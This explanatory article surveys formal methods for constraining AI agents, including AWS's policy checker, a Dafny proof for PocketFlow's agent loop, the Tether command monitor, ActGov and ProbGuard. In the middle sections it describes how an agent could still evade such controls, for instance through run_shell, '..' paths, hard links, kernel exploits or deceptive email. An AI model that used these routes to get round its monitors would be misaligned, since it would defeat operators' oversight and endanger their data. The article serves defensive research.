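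Agreement is weaker evidence when the models tend to make the same mistakes. If three models each have a 10 percent chance of misreading a sentence in a particular way, and their errors are independent, all three do so in only 0.1 percent of cases. If their errors always coincide, they agree on the wrong reading in 10 percent of cases, each time with full confidence. A policy that uses the word "loyal" without defining it could easily produce such an agreement, because the models may all assume the most common meaning.

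The solver also looks for rules that contradict each other, but fixing a contradiction can remove part of the policy. AWS gives the example of one rule that makes every full-time employee eligible for leave and another that makes everyone with six months of service or less ineligible. The two conflict for a full-time employee in their third month. AWS suggests merging them into a single rule that makes full-time employees with more than six months of service eligible. The merged rule is consistent, but it implies nothing about the employee in their third month. For that employee, the statement "you are eligible" used to conflict with the policy and would now come back as "satisfiable".

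### What the 99 percent figure measures

AWS advertises the service with "up to 99% verification accuracy". The figure in An and colleagues' paper that comes closest is what they call soundness, which isn't accuracy in the usual sense. They define it as 1 − r, where r is the number of statements that the service wrongly declares valid, divided by the number of all statements it examines. On a benchmark of 1,689 statements, the service wrongly approved 10:

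1 − 10/1689 ≈ 99.4 percent.

The denominator includes every statement the service doesn't approve, so a checker that approves nothing would score 100 percent. The table compares the service with a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that judges the statements directly.

| Method | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Share of approvals that are right | Share of valid statements approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
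| Three translations, all must agree | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| One translation | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |

The strictest setting approved only about one in seven of the valid statements. It classified 42.4 percent of all statements correctly.

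Most of the strict setting's lead in soundness over Sonnet 4.5 comes from approving fewer statements. It approved 179 statements, 5.6 percent of them wrongly, while Sonnet 4.5 approved 671, 7.3 percent of them wrongly. At the same error rate, Sonnet 4.5 would have made about 13 mistakes in 179 approvals, for a soundness of 99.2 percent. A bank may still prefer a checker that rarely approves anything but is seldom wrong, and the solver lists the rules behind each verdict, so an auditor can check it. However, users should expect about one in 18 "valid" verdicts to be wrong on material like this, not one in 100.

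Requiring three translations to agree reduced the wrong approvals from 27 to 10. Independent errors would almost never have coincided, so the remaining ten also suggest that the mistakes were related. Either the models shared some misreadings or the formal policy itself was wrong, in which case agreement on how to translate the question wouldn't help.

A "valid" verdict covers only what the policy has variables for. AWS gives the example of a student who claims that a fake doctor's note allows them to hand in homework late. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service may return "valid". It will probably list the fake note among the parts of the text it couldn't translate, but an application that ignores this list will miss it.

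### Platzer's objection and the replies

André Platzer, a co-author of the proof about distances between cars that Dennis and colleagues used, objects to this translation step in IEEE Spectrum's *AWS Greenlight Uses Formal Logic to Constrain AI Agents* (December 2026). If a language model drafts Greenlight rules that miss what people meant, a proof about those rules can't correct them. A successful proof may even make matters worse if it leads the shop to stop looking for mistakes in the rules.

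Many companies have no complete policy text to translate. According to CBINEWS, the analyst Frank Dickson considers turning business intent into formal rules the harder problem. He says most companies' policies are in folders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, or in unrecorded exceptions.

One reply to the objection is to test the rules. In Amazon's service, a policy writer can enter a question, an answer and the expected verdict, and the service reports any mismatch. A mismatch can come from the rules or from the translation of the question. The solver can also generate test cases directly from the rules. An and colleagues point out that the correct result of such a case is certain, so if a person disagrees with it, the error must be in the rules.

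Tests can also give a rough estimate of how often the rules are wrong. Suppose the shop's owner reviews 300 randomly chosen refund requests and agrees with the formal rules on all of them. If the rules were wrong on 1 percent of requests, the chance of agreement on all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The owner can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 percent for requests like these. An attacker won't choose requests at random, though, and may find the few on which the rules are wrong.

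Counterexamples make better use of a reviewer's time than random samples. The owner doesn't have to read Cedar to answer the question "Should a customer of six years with one order last year get an automatic refund?", and the answer can settle within a few minutes what "loyal" means. But a solver searching for these cases uses only the variables in the rules. If neither rule has a variable for fraud, no counterexample will involve a loyal customer who has already claimed refunds for six broken vases.

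*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a criterion for a correct translation, which it calls mutual entailment. Write N for the policy in natural language and P for the formal one. They have to agree on every decision, in every state that the system can reach:

for every reachable state s and action a, N permits a in s ⇔ P permits a in s.

This is stricter than the consistency checks, which involve only P, and stricter than VeriGuard's proof, which relates P to constraints that a language model wrote. The paper acknowledges that nobody can check the criterion directly, because N is ambiguous and any automatic judge of what N permits can be wrong. It proposes relaxing the criterion and names three open problems.

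The first step is grounding, in which the people involved agree on a set of predicates, which are named conditions such as "loyal", "sensitive" or "trusted site", and on how the system decides whether each one is true. Until somebody defines "loyal", N does not determine an answer for the customer of six years, so there is no answer for P to match. If the shop defines "loyal" as at least ten orders in the past year, a reviewer can see at once that the rule about years is wrong. The owner still has to choose the definition, because no proof can do that, but it is in one place and every rule can use it.

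One way to make the comparison of N with P more reliable is to restrict how people may write the policy or which formal rules are allowed. Another is to restrict the translation between them, as *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) does. The system translates English into an intermediate form, then into linear temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events. The second translation follows fixed steps that preserve the structure of the intermediate form, so a language model can still misread the English but can't introduce an error into this later step.

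The last problem is to bound how far P may differ from N and to keep the two consistent as the policy changes during a task. The estimate from 300 reviewed refunds is such a bound, but it holds only for one version of the rules and one mix of requests.

Agreed predicates also need software that evaluates them correctly. In the medical rules of Mondl and colleagues, an order may be urgent only if the value `user_specified_urgency` is true. A separate program sets this value by searching the user's messages for phrases such as "rush", "right away" and "urgent". If the search ignores context, the message "this isn't urgent" sets the value to true, and the rule no longer blocks an urgent order, even though the rule is correct and Cedar applies it correctly.

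## Proving that agent software enforces its policy in PocketFlow

A formal rule that matches what the shop's owner meant still depends on software to apply it. One unchecked path, like the forgotten retry path in the refund example, is enough for the agent to break the rule. Ruling this out requires a proof that the software running the agent checks the rule on every path from the model's output to an effect.

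*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves policy enforcement for PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines. An agent framework is a library that runs the loop around a language model. LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK are larger examples. A PocketFlow program is a graph. Each node does one piece of work and ends by naming an action, and the framework then follows the edge with that label to the next node.

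Sankar and colleagues prove properties of the checker that decides whether to allow a call. Moon and Varshney prove a property of the loop, and as far as they know, they are the first to do this for an agent framework.

### An AI that can return any action

The proof represents the language model as a method that could return any value of type `Action`, a technique that verification researchers call havoc. Moon and Varshney declare this method, `GetActionFromLLM`, in Dafny, the program verifier that *Soteria* also uses. The declaration has no body and specifies only the return type, so Dafny accepts the proof only if the loop behaves correctly for every value of that type.

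Havoc over-approximates every model that could sit behind the method, so the Dafny proof covers an honest model, a model that follows an attacker's instructions and a random number generator alike. The proof assumes nothing about training or intentions, but it does assume that a parser has already turned the model's text into an `Action`.

### From a requested action to an event

Moon and Varshney describe the loop as a labelled transition system, which has five parts:

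- a set of states, which for PocketFlow record the files read so far, the tools called so far and the number of steps taken
- a set of actions that the AI can request
- a set of boundary events, which are the effects that the loop lets through to the outside world
- an initial state
- a set of possible steps, where each step means that action a in state s can produce event e and lead to state s′.

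Every state and action must have at least one possible step, so the loop needs a defined response even to an action it refuses.

The boundary policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that is true or false of a single step. PocketFlow's interface has four types of action, and its policy has three clauses. A read event must be for a file under a chosen workspace folder, a tool-call event must name a tool on an allowlist, and a step event may occur only while the loop is within its step limit. Three invariants (statements true in every state the loop can reach) follow: all recorded reads are inside the workspace, all recorded tool calls are on the allowlist, and the step counter never exceeds its limit.

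The policy separates the action from the event because the AI controls only the action. Suppose the workspace is `/work/shop`, the agent has read nothing yet, and it asks for `/home/owner/keys.txt`.

1. The loop receives the action "read `/home/owner/keys.txt`". Under havoc, Dafny has to consider this request along with every other.
2. The loop compares the path with `/work/shop` and finds that it doesn't match.
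3. The loop emits a no-effect event and leaves the list of recorded reads empty.
4. The step satisfies Π, because the clause about files applies only to read events and this isn't one. The invariant about recorded reads also remains true, since the list hasn't changed.

The formal rule can still differ from what people mean by "inside the workspace". In the Dafny lemma, a path satisfies the rule if its text starts with the workspace folder's path. The path `/work/shop/../../home/owner/keys.txt` starts that way, but each `..` moves up one folder, so it leads to `/home/owner/keys.txt`. The path `/work/shop-private/keys.txt` also starts with the right characters but is in a different folder. Unless other code cleans up the paths first, the loop would allow both reads without violating its formal policy. Warlock.js' *Use a workspace*, the documentation of another framework, describes a safer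 check that finds where a path leads, including through links, before comparing it with the permitted folders.

### Refinement and the soundness theorem

The loop has many details that the policy doesn't mention, such as which node is active. Moon and Varshney therefore use two transition systems with the same set of actions. The abstract system, with subscript M, is a simple specification of safe behaviour. The concrete system, with subscript I, describes how the loop operates. The proof shows that the abstract system obeys its policy and that the concrete system refines the abstract one, which means that every concrete step has a safe abstract counterpart.

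Write ~ for "matches", a relation between abstract and concrete states and between abstract and concrete events. Refinement requires three conditions:

- **R1, initial states.** The two initial states match.
- **R2, steps.** Suppose s_M ~ s_I, and the concrete system can respond to action a with event e_I and move to s_I′. Then the abstract system can respond to the same action with some event e_M and move to some state s_M′, where e_M ~ e_I and s_M′ ~ s_I′.
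- **R3, safety.** For any two steps matched in this way, Π_M(s_M, a, e_M, s_M′) ⇒ Π_I(s_I, a, e_I, s_I′).

R3 is needed because whoever writes the proof chooses what counts as a match. They could declare that the abstract no-effect event matches a concrete read of the owner's keys. That would make R2 easy to prove, but R3 would fail, because the abstract step obeys the policy and the concrete step doesn't.

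The soundness theorem has two premises. The abstract system satisfies Π_M at every step for every possible sequence of actions, and R1 to R3 hold. It follows that the concrete system satisfies Π_I at every step, whatever AI chooses the actions. The proof is by induction:

1. Take any AI and any run of the concrete system, with actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on.
2. By R1, the initial states match.
3. If the states match after i steps, R2 supplies an abstract step for the same action aᵢ, and the states after it match as well. The states therefore match throughout the run.
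4. These abstract steps form a run of the abstract system with exactly the AI's actions. The first premise covers every sequence of actions, so Π_M holds at each step.
5. By R3, Π_I holds at each step of the concrete run.

The proof does not depend on how the AI chooses its actions. If the AI chooses at random, the proof applies to each possible outcome separately. If a retry path released a file without the check, Dafny would reject the proof, provided that the concrete system includes that path as one of its steps.

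### Generating and checking the proof

Experts usually write such systems and proofs by hand, which has kept the method rare. Moon and Varshney automate most of the work with Claude Opus 4.7, and use Claude Sonnet 4.6 to explore the source code. Their pipeline, itself a PocketFlow program, has seven phases:

1. Map the workflow's graph and list what the loop must guarantee along each edge.
2. Describe the types of data that the nodes exchange.
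3. Write the Dafny specification, model and proof for each path.
4. Put the result through three quality gates.
5. Run Dafny on the proof.
6. If Dafny rejects it, classify the failure as an unproved obligation, a missing annotation or an error in the model.
7. Repair the proof file and return to the gates.

In the third phase, Claude derives the safety property without seeing the program's code. It gets only the interface description from the second phase and a template of the properties to be proved. This "information barrier" is meant to stop Claude from turning whatever the code does into the policy. If a loop released every file, "the loop releases the requested file" would describe it accurately but wouldn't protect anything. Some information can still get past the barrier. The interface description comes from the same code, and Claude may have seen PocketFlow in training because it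 has been public since 2024.

The first gate checks that Dafny can parse and type-check the files within 30 seconds. The vacuity gate removes most of the invariant and empties the proofs of the lemmas. Dafny must reject this version, since otherwise the specification contains nothing that needs proving. For the discrimination gate, a language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file, and Dafny must reject the altered file.

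Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two workflows, a file-reading agent and an agent that answers questions from retrieved documents. They ran each workflow once with the barrier and once without it. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path, and a run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Runs without the barrier used 25 to 56 percent more tokens, because Claude also had to read the code while deriving the property. Every path passed all three gates and Dafny accepted every final proof, but one of the specifications was defective.

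### A specification that was true of an empty list

A statement about every member of a list is true if the list is empty, and logicians call it vacuously true. For example, "Every refund in this log is below 500 dollars" is true of a log with no refunds, even if the log is empty because nobody connected it to the payment service.

The document workflow had this problem. Its most sensitive effect is reading a document, so the program keeps a list called `docs_read` and compares each new document with `allowed_docs`. The pipeline's template has no fields with these names, only `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`. In the run without the barrier, Claude saw that the program's list had no counterpart in the template and left `tool_calls` unchanged at every node. Dafny then proved

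for every t in `tool_calls`, t is in `allowed_tools`

about a list that is always empty. The statement would stay true if the agent read every confidential document in the collection.

With the barrier in place, Claude couldn't see the mismatch and used the template's names for the documents. Reading a document added an entry to `tool_calls`, and that entry had to be in `allowed_tools`. This specification restricts what the agent can read, but a reader has to rely on a comment in the file to know that "tools" means documents.

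The gates missed the defect because they tampered with other parts of the proof, and Dafny rejected the damaged versions for reasons unrelated to documents. Moon and Varshney conclude that the gates are necessary but not sufficient, and propose also checking that each list in the safety property can be non-empty in some reachable state. Cedar's search for permits that no request can satisfy is similar. The new check would have caught this defect, but it would miss a model that records one kind of document read and omits another, since the list would then have entries.

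A statement can also be empty because its premise is impossible. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues for translating mathematics into formal statements. The original text deliberately states that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51, when the correct value is 45. A language model translated it into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the implication became provable. The wrong type for x is easy to overlook because the formula itself is an exact copy.

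Such mistakes are common even in benchmarks. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verified programs in Lean, and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. Using a second language model as a reviewer catches only some of these mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, in which language-model reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

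### Effect exclusivity and the shell command

The theorem is about events in a transition system. To apply it to the files and money that the shop's owner cares about, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, which means that the agent can cause external effects only through the verified loop and that each such effect corresponds to an event in the model. The first condition is complete mediation. The second matters because a call can pass through the loop and still do something that its event doesn't describe.

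Moon and Varshney say that a general shell or `eval` command collapses the guarantee. Suppose the allowlist contains `run_shell`, which runs any command the agent writes. The loop refuses a direct request to read `/home/owner/keys.txt`, so the agent calls `run_shell` with the command `cat /home/owner/keys.txt`, which prints the same file. The loop emits a tool-call event for a tool on the allowlist, which the policy permits. The list of recorded reads is still empty, and all three invariants are still true. The same tool can delete the workspace or send a customer database to a stranger, so the proof establishes only that the agent uses an approved tool.

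Warlock.js warns users that its list of permitted commands "does not contain what an allowed process does once it runs". It recommends running an untrusted agent inside a container or small virtual machine, which limits the damage any command can do.

Ordinary tools have a milder form of the problem. PocketFlow's invariant covers which tool the agent calls but not the call's contents, so if `refund` is on the allowlist, a 900-dollar refund satisfies it. The general form of Π can include the amount, but someone has to write that clause and prove it. An interface with a separate action for each permitted operation makes this easier. For example, if no action deletes files, the agent can't request a deletion. Moon and Varshney argue that safety work should move towards designing such narrow interfaces. PocketFlow is an easy case, since larger frameworks may need dozens of action types, and the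 pipeline hasn't yet been tried on one.

The trusted base also includes the concrete policy, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and the parser that turns the model's text into an `Action`. If the parser used Python's `eval` function to read a tool's arguments, a model could put a program where a file name belongs, and the program would run before the verified loop received anything. The paper also includes the matching relations in the trusted base, which seems stricter than necessary because they don't appear in the theorem's conclusion. A bad choice of relations can make the proof fail, but it can't make the conclusion false.

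The theorem doesn't cover Python, the operating system or the hardware. Moon and Varshney rank safety methods by the situations they cover, with tests at the bottom, methods that depend on a distribution of inputs above them, and their own "universal" guarantee at the top. That order is right for actions that pass through the interface, but a tester who tries to escape the sandbox through a flaw in the Linux kernel is examining a situation that the guarantee doesn't cover.

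### A model of the code and the code itself

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, described asking Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, the company's library for building agents. Claude wrote versions of the code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the timing of events).

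Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs but say it does not show that the code is correct. As with any under-approximation, an engineer can confirm a reported bug in the real program, but a proof that no bug exists may not hold for that program. Claude might have dropped an error path or assumed that two functions never run at the same time, and the proof would still succeed.

Two examples that Tolmach and Klaus take from the SysMoBench benchmark show how much such a model can differ from its program. When asked to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data in agreement, Claude returned essentially the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. A model of ZooKeeper, another system for coordinating servers, kept old votes because it stored votes in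 a set, whereas the real program overwrites a server's old vote with its new one. Across leading language models, the specifications scored almost 100 percent for syntax and about 46 percent for agreement with the code.

Moon and Varshney avoid part of this gap by running Python that Dafny's compiler generates from the verified loop. The original PocketFlow is handwritten, so the proof covers it only if the Dafny version describes it accurately. The compiler is unproved, so the generated program was also tested on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. The tests check only that record, so a program that opened a forbidden file without recording it could pass.

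The concrete system also leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults, so the proof couldn't reveal a bug like the double payment caused by simultaneous refund calls.

The gap is smaller when the proof is about the compiled program, the instructions that the processor executes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These narrow properties, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), concern whether a program exits normally, without a crash or a memory error, when it starts from one of 239 entry points with an input below 64 megabytes. The proofs still use a model, but it describes a type of processor and the Linux environment instead of each library, so one careful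 description of the processor can be reused for every program compiled for it.

Richer properties can also be proved. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the Signal messaging protocol in machine code, including that messages are authentic and that past messages stay secret after a later break-in. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor. People have to get only those trusted lines right, but there are still far more of them than there are in PocketFlow. The proof covers a small one-to-one messaging program that uses Signal's library, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

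Nobody has yet published a proof of this kind for a widely used agent framework. Such a proof would remove the compiler from the trusted base, but it would not make `run_shell` any less dangerous.

### Whether the guarantee weakens as models improve

Moon and Varshney call their guarantee "invariant to model capability" over the modelled boundary. According to the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' announcement of Moon's talk, *Containment Verification*, the proof applies even to a superintelligent or adversarial system.

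The theorem also holds for cleverer models, because havoc already includes every sequence of actions they could request. Testing can't give this guarantee, because tests of current models won't include attacks that none of those models can devise.

Taken literally, effect exclusivity requires that no route around the loop exists, which depends on the software, not the model. The software under an agent has millions of lines of code that have not been proved correct, and some of them are almost certainly wrong. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that gave ordinary programs full control of a machine and stayed undiscovered for nearly a decade. During those years, effect exclusivity was false for many systems that seemed safe. In practice, those systems relied on the weaker condition that nothing running inside them could find and use the flaw. A more capable model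 is more likely to break that condition.

That weaker condition depends on the model, although the theorem is true whichever model the agent uses. Suppose a company runs its agent 10,000 times a day on a system with one such flaw. If the model finds a working exploit once in a million runs, the company can expect a breach about every 100 days. If a better model finds one in every hundred runs, it can expect 100 breaches a day.

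Current models are already good at finding software vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that by May 2026, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in critical software in a project built around Claude Mythos Preview. Verified programs can also be vulnerable because they run on unverified ones. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes feeding generated inputs to a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The inputs exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs need.

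A narrow interface still helps against a model that is looking for such flaws. An agent that can only read files in one folder can attack through little besides file names, while an agent with a shell can write and run its own exploit. Better models also help defenders, who can use them to find flaws first or to prove that a component has no flaws of a certain kind. Tolmach and Klaus mention seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines with a proof that its code does what its specification requires, though the proof took years of expert work. How strong the guarantee is in practice therefore depends on whether operators repair the lower layers and prove them correct faster than agents learn to break into them.

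Capability also matters for actions that the policy permits. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the method does not cover deception and manipulation, because these depend on what a message means. If the allowlist includes an email tool, the loop will let through a lie to the shop's manager however convincing it is, and a more capable model writes more convincing lies.

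## Models of agent behaviour built from observation

The proof about PocketFlow's loop covers which tool the agent calls, but not what a `run_shell` command does to files and servers. A guarantee about those effects requires observing them, and watching the current command can support a proof of what that command does. Developers also use records of past runs to draft or relax an agent's rules and to predict what it will do next. These records are weaker evidence than watching the current command, because the agent may do something that no log contains.

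### Identifying what a command does

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a system, built mainly at Google DeepMind and Google, for agents that type commands into a terminal. One command can start a script that reads files and contacts servers, and the text of the command may reveal neither. Running it normally to find out would be too late to stop a leak. Tether handles each command in four steps:

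1. The command runs in a sandbox. It can read the real files, but its changes go to a temporary layer, and a local proxy holds its network requests.
2. Tether records the command's system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program.
3. A component called Isolate translates this record into a sequence of 11 possible abstract actions, such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`.
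4. A monitor written in Lean checks the actions against a policy. If it allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

The monitor labels each file's confidentiality as Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. When a command copies a file, the copy gets the same label. Suppose a company's inventory is Sensitive, a status report is Public, and the policy allows uploads of Public files only.

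| Command | Inferred action | Report's label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | `uploadNet` | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | `copy` | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report again | `uploadNet` | Sensitive | Refuse |

The first and third commands are identical, so a rule about the text of a single command can't distinguish them. Dogwood, AWS's language for rules over sequences, can distinguish them by searching its log for the copy. But it needs another rule to catch an agent that copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file to the report. Covering every chain of up to k copies takes m + m² + … + m^k patterns, where m is the number of ways to copy a file. With three ways and up to four copies, that is 120 patterns, whereas one rule using labels covers chains of any length.

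The monitor also keeps a label T for the agent's memory, because a model that has read a secret can retype it in a message. When the agent reads a file with label ℓ, T becomes T ⊔ ℓ, the more restrictive of the two labels. None of the 11 actions lowers T. Under the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, an agent that has read one Sensitive file therefore cannot upload anything, even a Public file, to an outside server for the rest of the run.

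### What Tether proves and what it tests

Sistla and colleagues proved some general properties of the policy language in Lean, for instance that adding a permissive rule never overrides a refusal. They also proved that seven invariants of the 24-rule policy used in their tests hold from any starting state and after any finite sequence of allowed actions. A language model wrote the proofs and Lean checked them.

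One invariant is that Secret data never enters the agent's memory if the memory contains none at the start. The part about labels has a short proof by induction. At the start, T is at most Sensitive. Only reading a file and receiving data from the network change T, and the policy allows them only if the data's label is at most Sensitive, so T stays at most Sensitive after every step. That alone wouldn't help if the labels were wrong, so the invariant also uses a separate definition of how data flows along a sequence of actions. Under that definition, nothing labelled Secret at the start ever flows into the agent's memory.

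The agent in these proofs can perform any sequence of abstract actions, much like PocketFlow's havoc model. Observation only supplies the names of the actions that the real agent has just attempted, and doesn't narrow what the modelled agent might do.

Nobody has proved that Isolate supplies the right names, so it belongs to the trusted base, along with the operating system kernel, the tracing software and the proxy. Isolate is designed to over-approximate, so if a script reads `a.txt` and later writes `b.txt`, it reports a flow from one to the other, even if the script wrote something unrelated. Missed flows are the dangerous errors. An early version of Isolate missed hard links, which give an existing file a second name. If a Secret file gets a second name that the monitor treats as Public, the monitor will allow the file to be uploaded, even though every theorem about the monitor still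 holds.

Sistla and colleagues looked for such errors with random tests. A generator produces a chain of file operations and works out the correct abstract actions directly. It also turns the chain into a real shell script, choosing at random among Linux's many ways of moving data. Isolate observes the script, and the test compares the resulting decision and labels with the correct ones. This tests known ways of moving data well, but it can't cover any that the generator lacks.

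The team also had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get past the monitor in ten tasks. The attack success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions of Tether as the team fixed the gaps it found. The test had only ten tasks, and a second model discarded any command outside Tether's intended scope.

The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system administration. Tether stopped all 344 attacks and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 percent. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model judges each command, stopped 315 attacks and 9.7 percent of the harmless runs. When Auto Mode also received Tether's policy, it stopped 307 attacks and 3.5 percent of the harmless runs. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, and 17 came from commands such as a search of the whole disk, which opens every file, including the secret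 ones.

The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could trace every action. Judging 28.2 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other requires understanding the content, for example to tell whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious, and no monitor of this kind can do that. A further 36.3 and 71.5 percent, respectively, use background processes or databases, which Tether can detect and block but can't yet follow. The team also refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so the false alarm rate on unfamiliar work may be higher.

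### Drafting rules from traces and failures

Tether's policy came from a loop in which a language model proposed rules, replayed runs exposed faults in them, and Lean checked that the invariants still held. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) centres its system on a similar loop. Greenlight also drafts rules from logs, but *ActGov* publishes its rules and measures the results.

A language model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, traces of ordinary tasks and records of attacks. The traces can justify granting a permission, but the attack records can only justify removing or restricting one. An attacker therefore can't gain a permission by getting an attack into the evidence, unless somebody mistakes the attack for ordinary work.

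The rules refer to a fixed set of facts about each tool call. Before a refund, for instance, one fact could record whether the user's task permits refunds and another where the account number came from. The possible origins include the user's own request, untrusted content and "unknown". Because every fact has finitely many values, the SMT solver Z3 can check a proposed set of rules against a safety requirement for all combinations. It looks for facts r and a decision v that satisfy

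Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Safe(r, v),

where Domain says that the facts are a legal combination, Policy that the rules produce decision v, and Safe that the decision meets the requirement. A solution is a counterexample, which goes back to the language model for another attempt. If there is none for any requirement, the rules can go to an administrator for approval. The rules then stay fixed while the agent runs.

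This check applies to the facts as recorded, and a language model still determines some of them at run time, such as where an account number came from. If a customer's email contains a fraudster's account number and the model records it as the user's own, the gateway can allow the payment without violating any verified rule.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks of attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. They developed the rules on half of the attack cases and tested them on the other half. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent's model.

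| Benchmark and defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, none | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn, ActGov | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| AgentDojo, none | 87.8% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo, ActGov | 75.5% | 71.3% | 0% |

With three other models, ActGov also kept the attack success rate at or below 0.7 percent on AgentDyn and at zero on AgentDojo. Progent, an earlier rule-based guard, let 1.4 percent of attacks succeed on AgentDyn with DeepSeek, but the agent completed only 21.7 percent of the tasks that contained no attack.

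The solver's contribution is unclear because there was no comparison with the same rules without its checks. Human review seems to have made the agent more useful, but the version with review also had a stronger drafting model and more rounds. When DeepSeek drafted the AgentDyn rules without review, the agent completed 53.3 percent of its tasks, and with rules from two smaller models it completed about 30 percent. Attacks remained rare throughout, so poor rules in this system tend to cause too many refusals.

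### Predicting a violation

A rule that refuses a forbidden action may come too late if every course of action left to the agent is already bad. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, estimates the chance of a violation in advance. In one example, a household robot must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

An expert first chooses the conditions that matter, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of true and false values is one state, so n conditions give at most 2^n states. The system then counts how often recorded runs move from each state to each other state. In the paper's example, 31 of 184 recorded steps from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, so the estimated probability is about 17 percent. The result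 is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one.

The chain gives the probability of ever reaching the forbidden state. Suppose that when the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on, it finishes and turns the stove off with probability 0.8 and walks out with probability 0.2. Once outside, it returns with probability 0.7, stays away for another step with probability 0.2 and exceeds the time limit with probability 0.1. Write x for the chance of an eventual violation from inside the kitchen and y for the chance from outside. Then

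x = 0.2y

y = 0.1 + 0.2y + 0.7x,

which gives y ≈ 0.15 and x ≈ 0.03. If the monitor acts whenever the chance of staying safe falls below 0.9, it will leave the robot alone while it cooks and step in as soon as it walks out.

Wang and colleagues tried two responses: stopping the agent and adding a warning to its prompt. The household agent used GPT-4o-mini, which is much weaker than current models.

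| Response | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings preserved most of the agent's usefulness, but they work only if the agent heeds them. Dantas and colleagues, who cite this experiment, consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety in agents. They note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

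The system also predicted violations by a simulated self-driving car, which doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.7, it gave a warning 38.7 seconds before a collision, but it also raised an alarm in every safe run. At 0.3, it raised no alarms in safe runs, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead, and the shortest were too late to act on.

### The conditions of the statistical guarantee

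ProbGuard's guarantee is of a type called "probably approximately correct". Let p be the true probability that a run stays safe and p̂ the probability computed from the learned chain. With enough recorded runs,

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability concerns the luck of the sample. Wang and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so in at least 95 percent of samples the estimate is within ten percentage points of the truth. Even then, the true chance of staying safe could be 0.82 when the monitor computes 0.92 and does nothing.

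For the household robot, the guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs, depending on the task. A weaker version, used for the car, requires 185 to 1,016. The figure of 185 matches a standard formula for estimating a single probability, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) ≈ 184.4. By the same formula, narrowing the error to a tenth of a percentage point would take about 1.8 million runs, because ε is squared. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply to the models that produced the results above, since the experiments used 30 runs per task or driving scenario.

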